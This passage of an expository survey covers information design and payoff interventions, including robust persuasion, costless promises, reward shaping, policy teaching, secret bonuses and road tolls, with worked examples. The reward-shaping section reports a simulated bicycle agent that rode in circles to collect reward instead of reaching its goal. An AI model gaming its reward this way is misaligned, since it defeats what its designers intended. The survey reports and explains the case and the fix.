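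The most she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, or a shade less, with both firms investing in every good state and half of the bad ones. When she wants them to invest, the state is good with probability 2/3. On average, the first firm then loses 1 if it invests alone and gains 2 if the other invests too, while the second firm loses 2 or gains 1. If the first firm comes first in the order two times in three, both break even:

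- First firm: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0
- Second firm: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0

If she included any more bad states, the firms' gains would add up to less than zero in either order, and one of them would refuse.

The designer can solve this kind of problem as if she were persuading a single agent, provided mainly that the total gain from all the agents switching in turn doesn't depend on their order and that the agents aren't too different. The imaginary agent's payoff is that total gain, which here is 2 + 4 = 6 in a good state and −7 − 5 = −12 in a bad one. Like the prosecutor, the designer mixes bad cases with the good ones until this agent's average payoff falls to zero. She also does best to have all the agents choose the same action, even though the two firms have different costs.

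She can't keep this guarantee if the firms compare their signals. Morris and colleagues prove that if she has to allow for the most damaging pattern of sharing, she can do no better than a public signal. A public signal starts investment only if it makes the first firm willing to invest alone, which requires a probability of at least 7/9 that the state is good. Both firms then invest at most 9/14 of the time, so the guaranteed average falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. The landlord would lose far more if her tenants compared letters. She would have to convince them that the probability of the customer existing was above 2/5, so she could guarantee optimising at most 2.5% of the time.

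Mathevet and colleagues had already solved a version of this investment game with identical firms. They work directly with agents' beliefs, including higher-order ones, and extend the concave envelope from the courtroom example to several agents. Their approach works under various assumptions about which equilibrium the agents play, not only the designer's worst case. Sequential obedience covers a narrower class of games but is easier to calculate with, because it turns the problem into a linear program with finitely many unknowns. Its general recipe for constructing signals uses more distinct signals than necessary. Mathevet and colleagues need far fewer in the example with identical firms, and Morris and colleagues leave open how few are needed in general.

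### Where the guarantee stops

Both methods rely on an existing reason to act. If everyone knew that the payoffs in the original warehouse table applied, both companies prioritising speed would be an equilibrium whatever the landlord wrote, because each could ignore its letters. The rare customer gives a company with the number 1 a reason to optimise that doesn't depend on its neighbour, and the other letters spread the effect. Without such a customer, the landlord would have to provide the reason herself, for example by paying.

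The chain also requires many steps of reasoning. A company with the number 60 optimises because it has worked out what a company with 59 would do, which depends on what a company with 58 would do, and so on down to 1. People rarely reason this far. If the companies could follow only ten steps, the guarantee would cover only the numbers up to 10. When there is no customer, both companies have numbers that low 9 times in 99.

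The landlord can shorten the chain by making each pair of numbers 1.4 times as likely as the one before. A company with a middle number then thinks its neighbour has the lower number with probability 1/2.4, or about 0.42, which is still above 2/5. Nine numbers are then enough instead of a hundred. But the rarer the customer, the longer the chain has to be, and no single length is enough for every case. Shallow reasoning can also help agents. In the email game, generals who thought only a few steps ahead could well attack after a dozen confirmations.

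Games without complementarities are harder to analyze. In a supermodular game, an agent never regrets choosing the high action when others also choose it. But if the firms are rivals, a later firm's investment can remove an earlier firm's reason to invest. Morris and colleagues can still treat the case where the designer wants everyone to choose the high action in every state, but each agent must then be willing to choose it whatever later agents do. With more than two actions, a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but they don't expect it to be sufficient in general.

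For very large groups, the signals can be simpler. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that in a binary-action supermodular game with a continuum of identical agents, the designer can achieve her best guarantee with the signals of a "global game", in which each agent gets a slightly noisy private reading of the state. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) also studies crowds in which no individual affects the total. One of its results, on partial implementation, is that the designer can divide the crowd into equal groups and send each a recommendation so that obeying is at least nearly optimal for everyone.

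*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) applies sequential obedience to the design of multi-agent systems, again as a linear program. It describes the designer as releasing information in sequence so that cooperation can build up. In the warehouse example, though, the landlord can deliver both letters at the same time, because the sequence exists only in the companies' reasoning.

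Some designers can make only public announcements, and the agents already have private information. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study this case under the worst-case assumption and find that the best policy leaves no agent uncertain about what the others will do. But if the designer cares only about the chance that the investment succeeds, the best policy may not always give better news in better states.

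A designer who can react during the game may be able to guarantee an outcome without settling for a worse one. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies dynamic coordination games with two actions. The designer stays silent as long as agents choose the action she prefers. If they start to turn away from it, she releases inconclusive public information, so that even bad news doesn't make them too pessimistic. This policy makes the best outcome she could achieve in any equilibrium the only equilibrium outcome, so there is no gap like the one between 1.9 and 1.5 firms. She also has no reason to abandon the policy if agents do turn away, so she doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

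## What can a change of payoffs achieve that a signal cannot?

Unlike a signal, a payment can get a rational agent to take an action that is worse than one particular alternative in every state. The action becomes strictly dominant if the payment for taking it exceeds the largest amount by which any alternative beats it in any state. If payoffs are bounded, a large enough payment always exists, so the main question is how little the designer can pay.

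### The cheapest way to get cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, staying silent instead of defecting adds one year to a suspect's sentence if the other is also silent and three if the other defects. Suppose the designer can pay the suspects money, and we measure each payment by the years of freedom it is worth to them. If she pays for silence regardless of what the other suspect does, she has to offer each suspect just over three years' worth to make silence the better choice in both cases. Both then stay silent, and she pays just over six years' worth in total.

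She can pay less if the amount depends on what both suspects do. Suppose she promises a silent suspect 1 if the other is also silent and just over 3 if the other defects. If the other is silent, silence is now worth −1 + 1 = 0, the same as defecting. If the other defects, silence is worth just over −5 + 3 = −2, slightly better than defecting. Silence is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, so both suspects stay silent and she pays 2 in total. Promising slightly more for mutual silence would break the remaining tie. She can't get mutual silence for less than 2, because a suspect who expected the other to stay silent would then gain by defecting.

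The payment of 1 for mutual silence is the same reward that only Alice heard about in the example from Mishra and colleagues. There, it wasn't enough to make her stay silent if she had any doubt about Bob. The second promise removes the effect of her doubt, and it costs the designer nothing if Bob has heard the promises too. If he hasn't, he defects while she stays silent, and the designer owes her just over 3.

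A designer who can impose fines may not have to spend anything. A fine of just over 3 for defecting deters both suspects, so neither ever pays it. But enforcement may still cost money. In the model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), an outside institution spends as much on punishing a player as the player loses. Its total spending on punishing defectors falls as they become rarer, whereas total spending on rewarding cooperators rises as more players cooperate.

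### A promise that costs nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising the agents payments that depend on the joint outcome. She can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but the agents trust her to keep her word. The paper assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A promise is a k-implementation of an outcome if agents who avoid dominated strategies can only reach that outcome, and the outsider never has to pay them more than k in total.

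In the warehouse, the landlord could promise 2.1 to any company that optimises space while its neighbour prioritises speed. The payoffs become:

| | B optimises space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A optimises space** | 9, 9 | 5.1, 6 |
| **A prioritises speed** | 6, 5.1 | 5, 5 |

Optimising is now strictly dominant for each company. It gives 9, compared with 6 for not optimising, if the neighbour optimises, and 5.1, compared with 5, if the neighbour doesn't. Both companies therefore optimise, and the landlord pays nothing. Giving each company a bonus of 2.1 for optimising, whatever its neighbour does, would lead to the same choices but cost her 4.2.

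Unlike her numbered letters, the promise works without the rare customer, and it doesn't require a company to think about its neighbour. Although no money changes hands, the promise is still a payoff intervention because it changes what two of the four outcomes are worth.

Monderer and Tennenholtz derive the price of any single outcome z in a finite game where every agent has at least two strategies. Let zᵢ be agent i's part in the outcome and z₋ᵢ the other agents' parts. The price is

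k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where x ranges over agent i's strategies. Each term is the most that an agent could gain by deviating while the others play their parts. The outsider has to cover that gain because she will actually owe the payment. She can promise as much as she needs to for every other situation, since those payments never come due.

An outcome therefore costs nothing to implement if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium, because at any other outcome some agent would gain by deviating alone. This includes bad equilibria. Someone who wanted both companies to prioritise speed could promise just over 3 to a company that prioritises speed while its neighbour optimises, and would also pay nothing. Getting A to optimise while B prioritises speed would cost 5, since A could gain 2 by switching and B could gain 3.

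The promise can also determine which agent gets the better role. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two users choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

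The outsider can't directly apply this method to randomised strategies if she sees only the agents' actions and not the coin tosses behind them. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore add a device that coordinates the agents' choices, and show that the outsider can then implement every correlated equilibrium without paying anything. In the game of Chicken, for example, the mediator could promise each driver a large reward for following an instruction if the other driver ignores theirs. The drivers would then have no reason to settle on a different equilibrium.

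### What can go wrong with a promise

The agents have to believe the outsider will pay. If a company thought the landlord would keep her promise only half the time, she would have to promise more than 4 instead of more than 2. She also can't easily build a reputation for paying, because when the promise works, the companies never see her keep it.

The promise costs the landlord something if the companies make mistakes. If each company independently prioritises speed by accident 5% of the time, the landlord pays about 0.2 on average, still far less than 4.2.

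An unnecessarily large promise can also give agents a reason to collude against the outsider. If both users choose the fast provider, they get 3 each and the outsider owes the first user 10, so they have 16 to share instead of the 10 they would get in total by choosing different providers. Promises of 1.1 to the first user and 4.1 to the second would still make each user's intended choice dominant. The users would then get at most 8.1 in total by sharing a provider, so they would gain nothing by colluding.

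The outsider must also see what the agents do, and sometimes that isn't enough. Suppose an agent knows which of two states holds, but the outsider sees only whether it chooses up or down. Against some action by the other player, up is worth 0 and down 7 in the first state, while up is worth 5 and down 4 in the second. The outsider wants up in the first state and down in the second. She would have to promise at least 7 more for up than for down, and also at least 1 more for down than for up. No payments satisfy both conditions, however large her budget, because she can't make them depend on a state she doesn't see.

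Monderer and Tennenholtz show that, despite hidden information, an outsider can implement some equilibria at no cost in certain auctions where each bidder pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Even without hidden information, finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard if the outsider would accept any of several outcomes.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Someone who trains a learning program can write its reward function directly. Programmers often add rewards to help a program learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards never change the best policy.

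The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of a single agent making a series of choices. In each state, the agent picks an action, gets a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards after each reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1, and lower values give later rewards less weight.

Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger in a set of slides, using a bicycle on a road that has four positions before the goal. Each move between positions has a payoff of -1, and moving from the last position to the goal has a payoff of 100, with no discounting. If the programmer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward between positions has a payoff of 2 and a move back still has a payoff of -1, so riding forward and back earns 1 each time. The bicycle can earn more by doing this forever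 than by going to the goal.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The program was maximising the reward they had written, but that reward was a poor measure of what they wanted.

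Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving forward from one position to the next now adds 3, but moving back subtracts 3, so riding forward and back costs 2, as it did originally. Every route from the first position to the goal earns exactly 9 more than before, so the best route is still the best.

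The same cancellation happens with discounting. At step t, the addition to the return is

γᵗ × [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ).

The first term at each step cancels with the second term of the next step. If the potentials are bounded and the process goes on forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't affect this amount, so the ranking of its policies stays the same.

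A loop can still earn extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For example, if every state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9, the agent gets an extra 1 at every step, even when going in circles. Circling gives it no advantage, though, because whatever it does, it gets the same extra 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potentials are wrong or change during training. But if training runs can end, the programmer generally has to set the potential of every end state to zero. Otherwise the agent might prefer to finish in a state just because it has a high potential.

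Ng and colleagues also prove that any other addition that depends on the agent's moves can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless it only rescales all the rewards. A programmer can use such an addition safely only if she knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping is a payoff intervention, but it can't change the behavior of an agent that already plans perfectly. It helps an agent that is still learning, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen observes that an ideal potential would be the best return the agent can get from each state. The immediate reward would then average zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one. The agent could find the best action without looking ahead, so the reward would in effect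 give it the programmer's knowledge.

### Paying for a different policy

To change the best policy of an agent that already plans well, the designer needs rewards that don't cancel out. Zhang and Parkes (2008) call this problem policy teaching in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*. The designer wants a particular target policy to be the agent's best choice. She can't rewrite the agent's own reward function, but she can add a payment Δ(s) to each state s. She can't punish the agent, and her budget is limited.

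In a companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes give the example of a child who stops at the park on the way home from school and stays there. In a simplified version, being in the park is worth 1 to him each period, getting home is worth 2 once, and his discount factor γ is 0.7. Staying in the park forever gives him a return of 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.33, while leaving after one period gives him 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, so he stays.

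Suppose his parents offer him a treat worth b for coming home. He leaves the park if 1 + 0.7 × (2 + b) is more than 3.33, so b must be more than about 1.33. If they used a potential-based reward instead, he would stay.

The landlord's promise was free because she had to pay only if a company's neighbour failed to do its part. The child has no such neighbour, so his parents have to pay him every time he comes home. The treat costs them about 0.93, discounted to the period when he decides to leave. If their budget is smaller than that, they can't teach him to come home.

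If the outsider has a fixed target policy, she can find the cheapest payments with a linear program. It minimises the expected discounted cost, subject to the budget and to the condition that the target action beats each alternative by a small margin in every state. The problem is NP-hard if she has no fixed target and wants the best policy for her that she can afford. On a 2008 desktop computer, Zhang and Parkes's method for this harder problem took about 20 seconds for maps with 16 positions and four to seven minutes for maps with 20.

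The outsider may also have to pay for actions, not just for reaching states. Suppose an agent can stay or move between two states, and the outsider wants it to stay wherever it is. If one state is worth more, an agent in the other will move there. If they are worth the same, the agent has no reason to prefer staying. She can solve this by paying it to stay.

### When the designer doesn't know what the agent wants

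When the child stays in the park, his parents learn that he prefers it to going home, but not by how much. To get him to leave by offering a treat, they need to know how strong that preference is, because a treat that is too small has no effect. Zhang and Parkes compare such a treat to a five-dollar discount on a car.

They propose that the outsider learn the agent's reward function by making offers. She guesses a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour so far and offers payments that would get the agent to follow the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent doesn't follow that policy, she rules out every reward function that doesn't fit its response and guesses again.

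Suppose the parents know that home is worth 2 to the child but not what the park is worth. If he stays at the park without a treat, the park must be worth at least 0.6 per period. If he turns down a treat of 1, it must be worth at least 0.9. If he then accepts a treat of 2, it is worth at most 1.2. The parents can stop there without learning the exact value, although the treat may be larger than necessary.

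Zhang and Parkes prove that for a fixed target, this process needs only a finite number of offers to either find payments that work or show that none exist within the budget. In simulations of the walk home, where the parents wanted the best policy they could afford, the most effective way of choosing offers needed fewer than seven rounds on average. These simulations assume that the child always plans perfectly, that his preferences don't change and that his parents can see his whole policy.

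Zhang and Parkes also assume that the agent doesn't think about future offers. A child who realised that turning down a treat of 1 would get him a treat of 2 might refuse the first offer even if it was enough to change his behaviour. Their main method doesn't allow for this kind of bargaining, but they say that a simple rule can still teach such an agent the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the available incentives are sufficient to induce that policy.

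## When should a designer inform, pay, or do both?

A designer can influence an agent with information only if the agent's choice depends on something it doesn't know. Payments can change almost any choice, but the designer usually has to fund them. Most research treats the two separately, although Kamenica points out in his review that a designer can use both, and suggests studying how best to combine them.

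### Paying the judge

Suppose the prosecutor can pay the judge t for each conviction, on the scale where a correct verdict is worth 1 to her. A conviction is worth V to him. (This is a worked calculation, not a published theorem, and in a real court the payment would be a bribe.)

If the judge thinks the probability of guilt is μ, convicting is worth μ + t to her and acquitting is worth 1 − μ. She therefore convicts if μ is at least (1 − t)/2. As before, the prosecutor's best conviction rate is the prior of 0.3 divided by this threshold, which gives 0.6/(1 − t). The rate reaches 100% at t = 0.4, where the threshold equals the prior and she convicts everyone without an investigation.

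The prosecutor's average net gain is

(V − t) × 0.6/(1 − t),

and its derivative with respect to t is 0.6(V − 1)/(1 − t)². The gain therefore rises with t exactly when V is above 1. If it is, he pays 0.4 and always gets a conviction. If V is below 1, he pays nothing and relies on the investigation.

The prosecutor gains from paying the judge only if a conviction is worth more than 1 to him, because a wrong verdict lowers the judge's payoff by 1. Among 100 defendants, the investigation alone produces 60 convictions. Paying 0.2 for each of 75 convictions costs 15 and adds 15 convictions. Paying 0.4 for each of 100 convictions costs 40 and adds 40, all of innocent people. Each extra conviction costs the prosecutor 1 in both cases, so if it is worth buying one, it is worth buying all 40.

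A budget limit can make the prosecutor use both methods. Suppose V is 2, but he can't pay more than 0.2 per conviction. With that payment, the judge convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.4, so payment alone doesn't secure a conviction. If he also runs an investigation that returns "guilty" for all of the guilty and 9/14 of the innocent, she convicts 75% of defendants. His average gain is 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, compared with 1.2 from the investigation alone. *A model of Bayesian persuasion with transfers* (Li, 2017) shows that limiting payments may lead a sender to produce more information. The same happens here, because a prosecutor who could pay 0.4 wouldn't have to investigate.

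He may also need both if the judge would lose her job for convicting anyone. Suppose she values the job at 2. Acquitting is then better for her by 1 even when the defendant is certainly guilty, so no evidence will lead her to convict unless he also pays her at least 1. If he pays exactly 1, she convicts defendants whose guilt is certain, and a perfect investigation gives him an average gain of 0.3(V − 1). Getting her to convict everyone without evidence would require paying 2.4. If V is between 1 and 3, his best choice is to pay 1 and investigate perfectly. At V = 2, for example, this gains him 0.3 on average, while evidence alone gains nothing and paying 2.4 loses 0.4.

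### A manager who can pay and inform

Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, solves the problem for a single agent with any finite number of actions and states. The sender can't charge the agent, only pay it. The method is the concave envelope from the courtroom example, applied to a different graph. At each belief, the height of the new graph is

max over a of { E[v(a)] − k × (E[u(a*)] − E[u(a)]) },

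where v and u are the sender's and agent's payoffs, a* is what the agent would do without payment, and k is what it costs the sender to give the agent 1. The term in round brackets is the smallest payment that gets the agent to take action a.

In Luo's main example, a manager wants an employee to join her favourite project, but the employee wants whichever of two projects suits him better, and he can also change teams. The manager's payoff comes first in each cell.

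| | Employee joins other project | Employee joins favourite project | Employee changes teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other project suits him** | 0, 1 | 2.5, −2 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Favourite project suits him** | 0, −2 | 2.5, 1 | −0.5, 0 |

Only the manager knows which project suits him. He initially thinks the probability that it is her favourite is 1/6.

- If she can only inform him, she tells him three times in four that the other project suits him, and otherwise says nothing. Her silence raises his belief to 2/3, which is just enough for him to join her favourite. Her average payoff is 5/8.
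- If she only pays him and reveals nothing, he expects 0.5 from the other project and −1.5 from her favourite. She has to pay him 2, which leaves her with 1/2. (Luo describes this as the case of full disclosure, but the figure fits no disclosure. Under full disclosure she would do best to pay nothing, for an average of about 0.42.)
- If she can do both, she tells him half the time that the other project suits him. Otherwise she says nothing, which raises his belief to 1/3, and offers him a bonus of 1 for joining her favourite. Her average payoff is 3/4.

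The combination works because information saves her more money at some beliefs than at others. When his belief is below 1/3, his best alternative is the other project. Good news about her favourite is also bad news about the other project, so raising his belief by 0.1 cuts the necessary bonus by 0.6. Above 1/3, his best alternative is to change teams, which is worth 0 to him in either case, so the same rise in belief saves her only 0.3. She therefore uses information to raise his belief to 1/3, then pays the bonus that is still needed. In the original courtroom example, the judge has no third option, so equal rises in belief save equal amounts until the judge is willing to convict unpaid.

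The employee doesn't benefit from the bonus, which leaves him indifferent, and the manager tells him less because she can pay. His average payoff falls from 0.75 when she can only inform him to 0.5 when she can do both.

Luo also studies a sender who meets the agent twice and can reward him today by promising him more information later. She pays him in the first period only if she has already promised to reveal everything in the second. Luo applies this result to Uber, which varies drivers' pay and shows them only some details of each trip. He argues that a loyalty programme like Uber's can be optimal.

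### Secret bonuses

When several agents depend on one another, a designer who pays them can also choose what each knows about the others' pay. The landlord's numbered letters worked only because a rare customer gave one company a reason to optimise whatever its neighbour did. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that an employer can provide that reason herself through pay.

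In their simplest example, a firm has two workers with one task each. A worker who works always completes the task, while one who shirks completes it with probability p. The project succeeds only if both tasks are complete. Suppose working costs each worker 1 and p is 1/2. The firm can't see who works, so it can pay bonuses only when the project succeeds. It wants to spend as little as possible while ensuring that the only equilibrium is for both to work.

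If a worker's colleague works, working raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 makes up for the effort. If the colleague shirks, working raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the bonus has to be 4. Offering each worker 2 makes mutual work an equilibrium, but mutual shirking is also an equilibrium. If contracts are public, the cheapest way to guarantee that both work is to offer one worker just over 4, which makes working dominant, and the other just over 2. The total is about 6, and two identical workers get very different pay. Eyal Winter found in 2004 that such unequal pay is optimal when contracts are public.

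The firm can do better by keeping the contracts secret. It picks a whole number n from 1 to 100 at random and tosses a coin to decide which worker gets n and which gets n + 1. Each worker sees only their own number and bonus:

- The firm offers a worker with the number 1 just over 4, so this worker works whatever the colleague does.
- A worker with a number from 2 to 100 thinks the colleague is equally likely to have the number below or the number above. If only a colleague with the lower number works, working raises the chance of success by 3/8 on average, so a bonus of just over 8/3 is enough.
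- A worker with the number 101 knows that the colleague has 100, and needs just over 2.

Both workers work in every equilibrium, by the same chain of reasoning as with the letters. The average total is about 5.34 and approaches 5.33 with more numbers.

The saving comes from spreading confidence evenly between the two workers. The necessary bonus falls from 4 to 2.67 as a worker's confidence that the colleague will work rises from 0 to 1/2, but only from 2.67 to 2 as that confidence rises from 1/2 to 1. Making both workers half sure of each other is therefore cheaper than making one certain and leaving the other with no assurance.

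Halac and colleagues extend this to any number of workers whose efforts complement one another. Their main theorem gives the lowest cost of a guarantee as

min over μ of Σᵢ P × cᵢ / gᵢ(μ),

where μ is a random ranking of the workers, P is the chance of success when everyone works and cᵢ is worker i's cost. The term gᵢ(μ) is the average amount that worker i adds to the chance of success if only those ranked ahead of i work. The firm can get as close as it likes to this cost by telling workers almost nothing about their actual rank. Equally productive workers with equal costs get the same bonus, so discrimination between them is no longer optimal.

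These bonuses are just large enough to satisfy sequential obedience, the condition that each agent is willing to act when only the agents before it act. In a 2022 note, Morris and colleagues apply their work on that condition to the same kind of problem, the joint design of information and payments in team production.

Workers with different costs get different bonuses. Suppose working costs one worker 1 and the other 2.25. Under the formula in the online appendix to a later paper by Halac and colleagues, the firm ranks the low-cost worker first 80% of the time. The bonuses are about 3.33 for the low-cost worker and 5 for the high-cost one. They total 8.33 with secret contracts, compared with 8.5 with public ones. The high-cost worker gets the larger bonus, but the low-cost worker gets more per unit of cost. If one worker's cost is at least four times the other's, the firm always ranks the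 low-cost worker first, and keeping contracts secret no longer saves it money.

Secret contracts can serve a firm better than public ones only if workers cannot prove their terms to one another. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay.

The later paper, *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2022), adds an unknown state of the world. Its main theorem splits the problem into two steps. The designer first chooses how the random ranking should depend on the state, then decides separately for each agent what to reveal about the ranking and the state.

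Suppose the first worker's task is equally likely to cost 1 or 2.25, and only the firm knows which. The second worker's task always costs 1. The appendix's formulas imply that the firm should tell only the first worker the cost. If the cost is high, the firm always ranks the second worker ahead and offers the first a bonus of 4.5. If the cost is low, the firm ranks the second worker ahead a third of the time and offers the first a bonus of 3. The second worker's bonus is 3 in both cases. The bonuses total 6.75 on average, compared with 6.83 if both workers knew the cost and 6.90 if neither did. Telling the first worker lets the firm match that worker's bonus to the cost. Because the second worker doesn't know the cost, the firm doesn't have to pay that worker more when they are likely to rank first.

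### Information and tolls on two roads

Road planners can use both information and tolls. They may know about roadworks that drivers haven't heard of, but information alone may not solve congestion, because each driver ignores the delay they cause others.

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same place. The side road always takes 60 minutes. The motorway takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it. On half of all days, roadworks on the motorway add another 60 minutes. Only the planner knows whether there are roadworks.

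If she says nothing, drivers expect the motorway to take 30 + 60x minutes. Half of them use it, which makes it as slow on average as the side road, so everyone expects a 60-minute journey. If she announces whether there are roadworks, everyone uses the motorway on clear days and the side road on days with roadworks, and each journey still takes 60 minutes. No other public announcement helps, because drivers keep joining the motorway until they expect it to be no faster than the side road.

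The lowest possible average is 52.5 minutes, with half of the drivers on the motorway on clear days and nobody on it during roadworks. The planner can get close to this with private recommendations. For example, a navigation app could recommend the motorway to 60% of drivers on clear days and to 20% during roadworks. A driver sent to the side road then thinks the probability of a clear day is 1/3, so they expect the motorway to take 1/3 × 36 + 2/3 × 72 = 60 minutes and have no reason to disobey. A driver sent to the motorway expects it to take 45 minutes. The average journey takes 54 minutes, and the best recommendations of this kind would reduce it only to about 53.8.

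| What the planner does | Average journey |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or any public announcement | 60 minutes |
| Charges the best fixed toll, without information | 56.25 minutes |
| Sends private recommendations (60% and 20%) | 54 minutes |
| Charges a fixed toll and announces roadworks | 52.5 minutes |

Without announcements, the best fixed toll is worth 15 minutes of a driver's time. It cuts the motorway's share of drivers to a quarter, but that share is the same on clear days and during roadworks. With announcements, the best toll is worth 30 minutes. Half the drivers then use the motorway on clear days and none do during roadworks, which is the best possible result. Without announcements, the same 30-minute toll would empty the motorway every day and bring the average journey time back to 60 minutes. In this example, announcements don't help without a toll, and the best toll depends on whether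 the planner makes announcements.

Drivers may still prefer the app because it lets them keep the saving. With the toll, motorway drivers on a clear day spend 30 minutes driving and pay the equivalent of another 30, so they are no better off than drivers on the side road. The planner keeps the whole gain as revenue, worth an average of 7.5 minutes per driver, unless she returns it.

She also has to convert 30 minutes into money. Chremos and Malikopoulos list the value of time among the things travellers know about themselves but a planner doesn't. If drivers value their time differently, a single toll is too high for some and too low for others. She can design the recommendations without knowing how much anyone values an hour, because they involve comparing only journey times.

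### Charging for information

A designer can also sell information. *Joint Information and Mechanism Design for Queues with Heterogeneous Users* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2021) describes a queue whose length is hidden from people as they arrive. The designer can see the length and charges them a tax for a recommendation to join or leave. Anyone who buys a recommendation has to follow it, but people can also join without one by paying a fixed price for the service.

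Joining when x people are waiting is worth v(x) to an ordinary user and 2v(x) to an eager one, where v(x) falls as the queue grows and may become negative. The designer doesn't know which type a user is, so he asks. The answer determines both the recommendation and the tax. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average of v(x) under the recommendations for ordinary and eager users, counting a recommendation to leave as 0. The taxes are

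- t₀ + q₁ for users who say they are ordinary, and
- t₀ + 2q₂ − q₁ for users who say they are eager,

where t₀ is an amount that applies to everyone. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos prove that if q₂ is at least q₁, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, and that these taxes earn the designer as much as possible.

For example, suppose q₁ is 1, q₂ is 3 and t₀ is 0, so the taxes are 1 and 5. An eager user who tells the truth gets 6 − 5 = 1. An eager user who claims to be ordinary pays less but gets a less useful recommendation, and so also gets 2 − 1 = 1. An ordinary user gets 0 by telling the truth and 3 − 5 = −2 by lying. The designer can't take away the eager user's gain of 1 without making a lie worthwhile.

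The taxes must also leave users willing to buy. If an ordinary user could gain 0.5 by joining without a recommendation, t₀ could be no higher than −0.5. This may give the designer a reason to make the queue worse. His best policy can send some users into a queue so long that joining harms them, probably because people who refuse to buy join the same queue, so a longer queue makes refusing less attractive.

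The tax is the same whichever recommendation a user gets, so unlike the motorway toll, it doesn't push the user towards joining or leaving. It determines who buys which information. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025) studies a similar seller who doesn't know what the buyer already believes and offers a menu of signals that hide the true data to different degrees, at different prices. In a related setting, *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) finds that a designer who chooses both what people learn about their own values and what they can get always does best by grouping different values together.

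### Choosing an instrument

What the designer can observe limits the choice most. To pay for an action, she has to see it or something that depends on it. If the firm could see effort, it could make working a dominant strategy by paying each worker just over 1 to work, for a total of about 2 instead of 5.33. A designer who sends signals doesn't have to see what agents do, but she has to know more about the state than they do or be able to arrange for them to learn about it.

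Signals are most useful when agents are unsure of the state and the action the designer wants is sometimes best for them even without payment. If the motorway never had roadworks and everyone knew it, no announcement or recommendation could get drivers off it, but a 30-minute toll would cut the average journey to 45 minutes. When the action the designer wants is dominated, as it is for the judge who fears for her job, the designer has to pay enough to make it best in at least one state. The designer can then use signals to avoid paying for it in the other states.

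A small budget is a reason to use signals only if the designer would have to pay in the outcome she wants. If she can see the agents' choices, they trust her and the outcome is already an equilibrium, a promise like the landlord's guarantees that outcome without her paying anything. In that case, a promise is the better choice if the agents are mainly unsure about one another. If she can reward only joint success, she has to pay to remove that doubt, but she can pay less by keeping the contracts secret, as long as the agents don't compare them.

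## Can an intervention on one agent move the whole group?

A designer who can reach only one agent has to rely on that agent to influence the others. The designer can have the agent commit to a strategy, as Company B did when it bolted its racking to the floor, or guide the agent's choices and let the rest of the group adapt.

### Committing to a dominated action

Mishra and colleagues analyse commitment with a game from Letchford and Conitzer (2010). It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, can commit to a strategy before the other, the follower, chooses. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

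| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is strictly dominant for the leader, because it gives the leader 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower expects top and plays left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower's best response is to play right. The leader then gets 3, and the follower gets 2 instead of 1.

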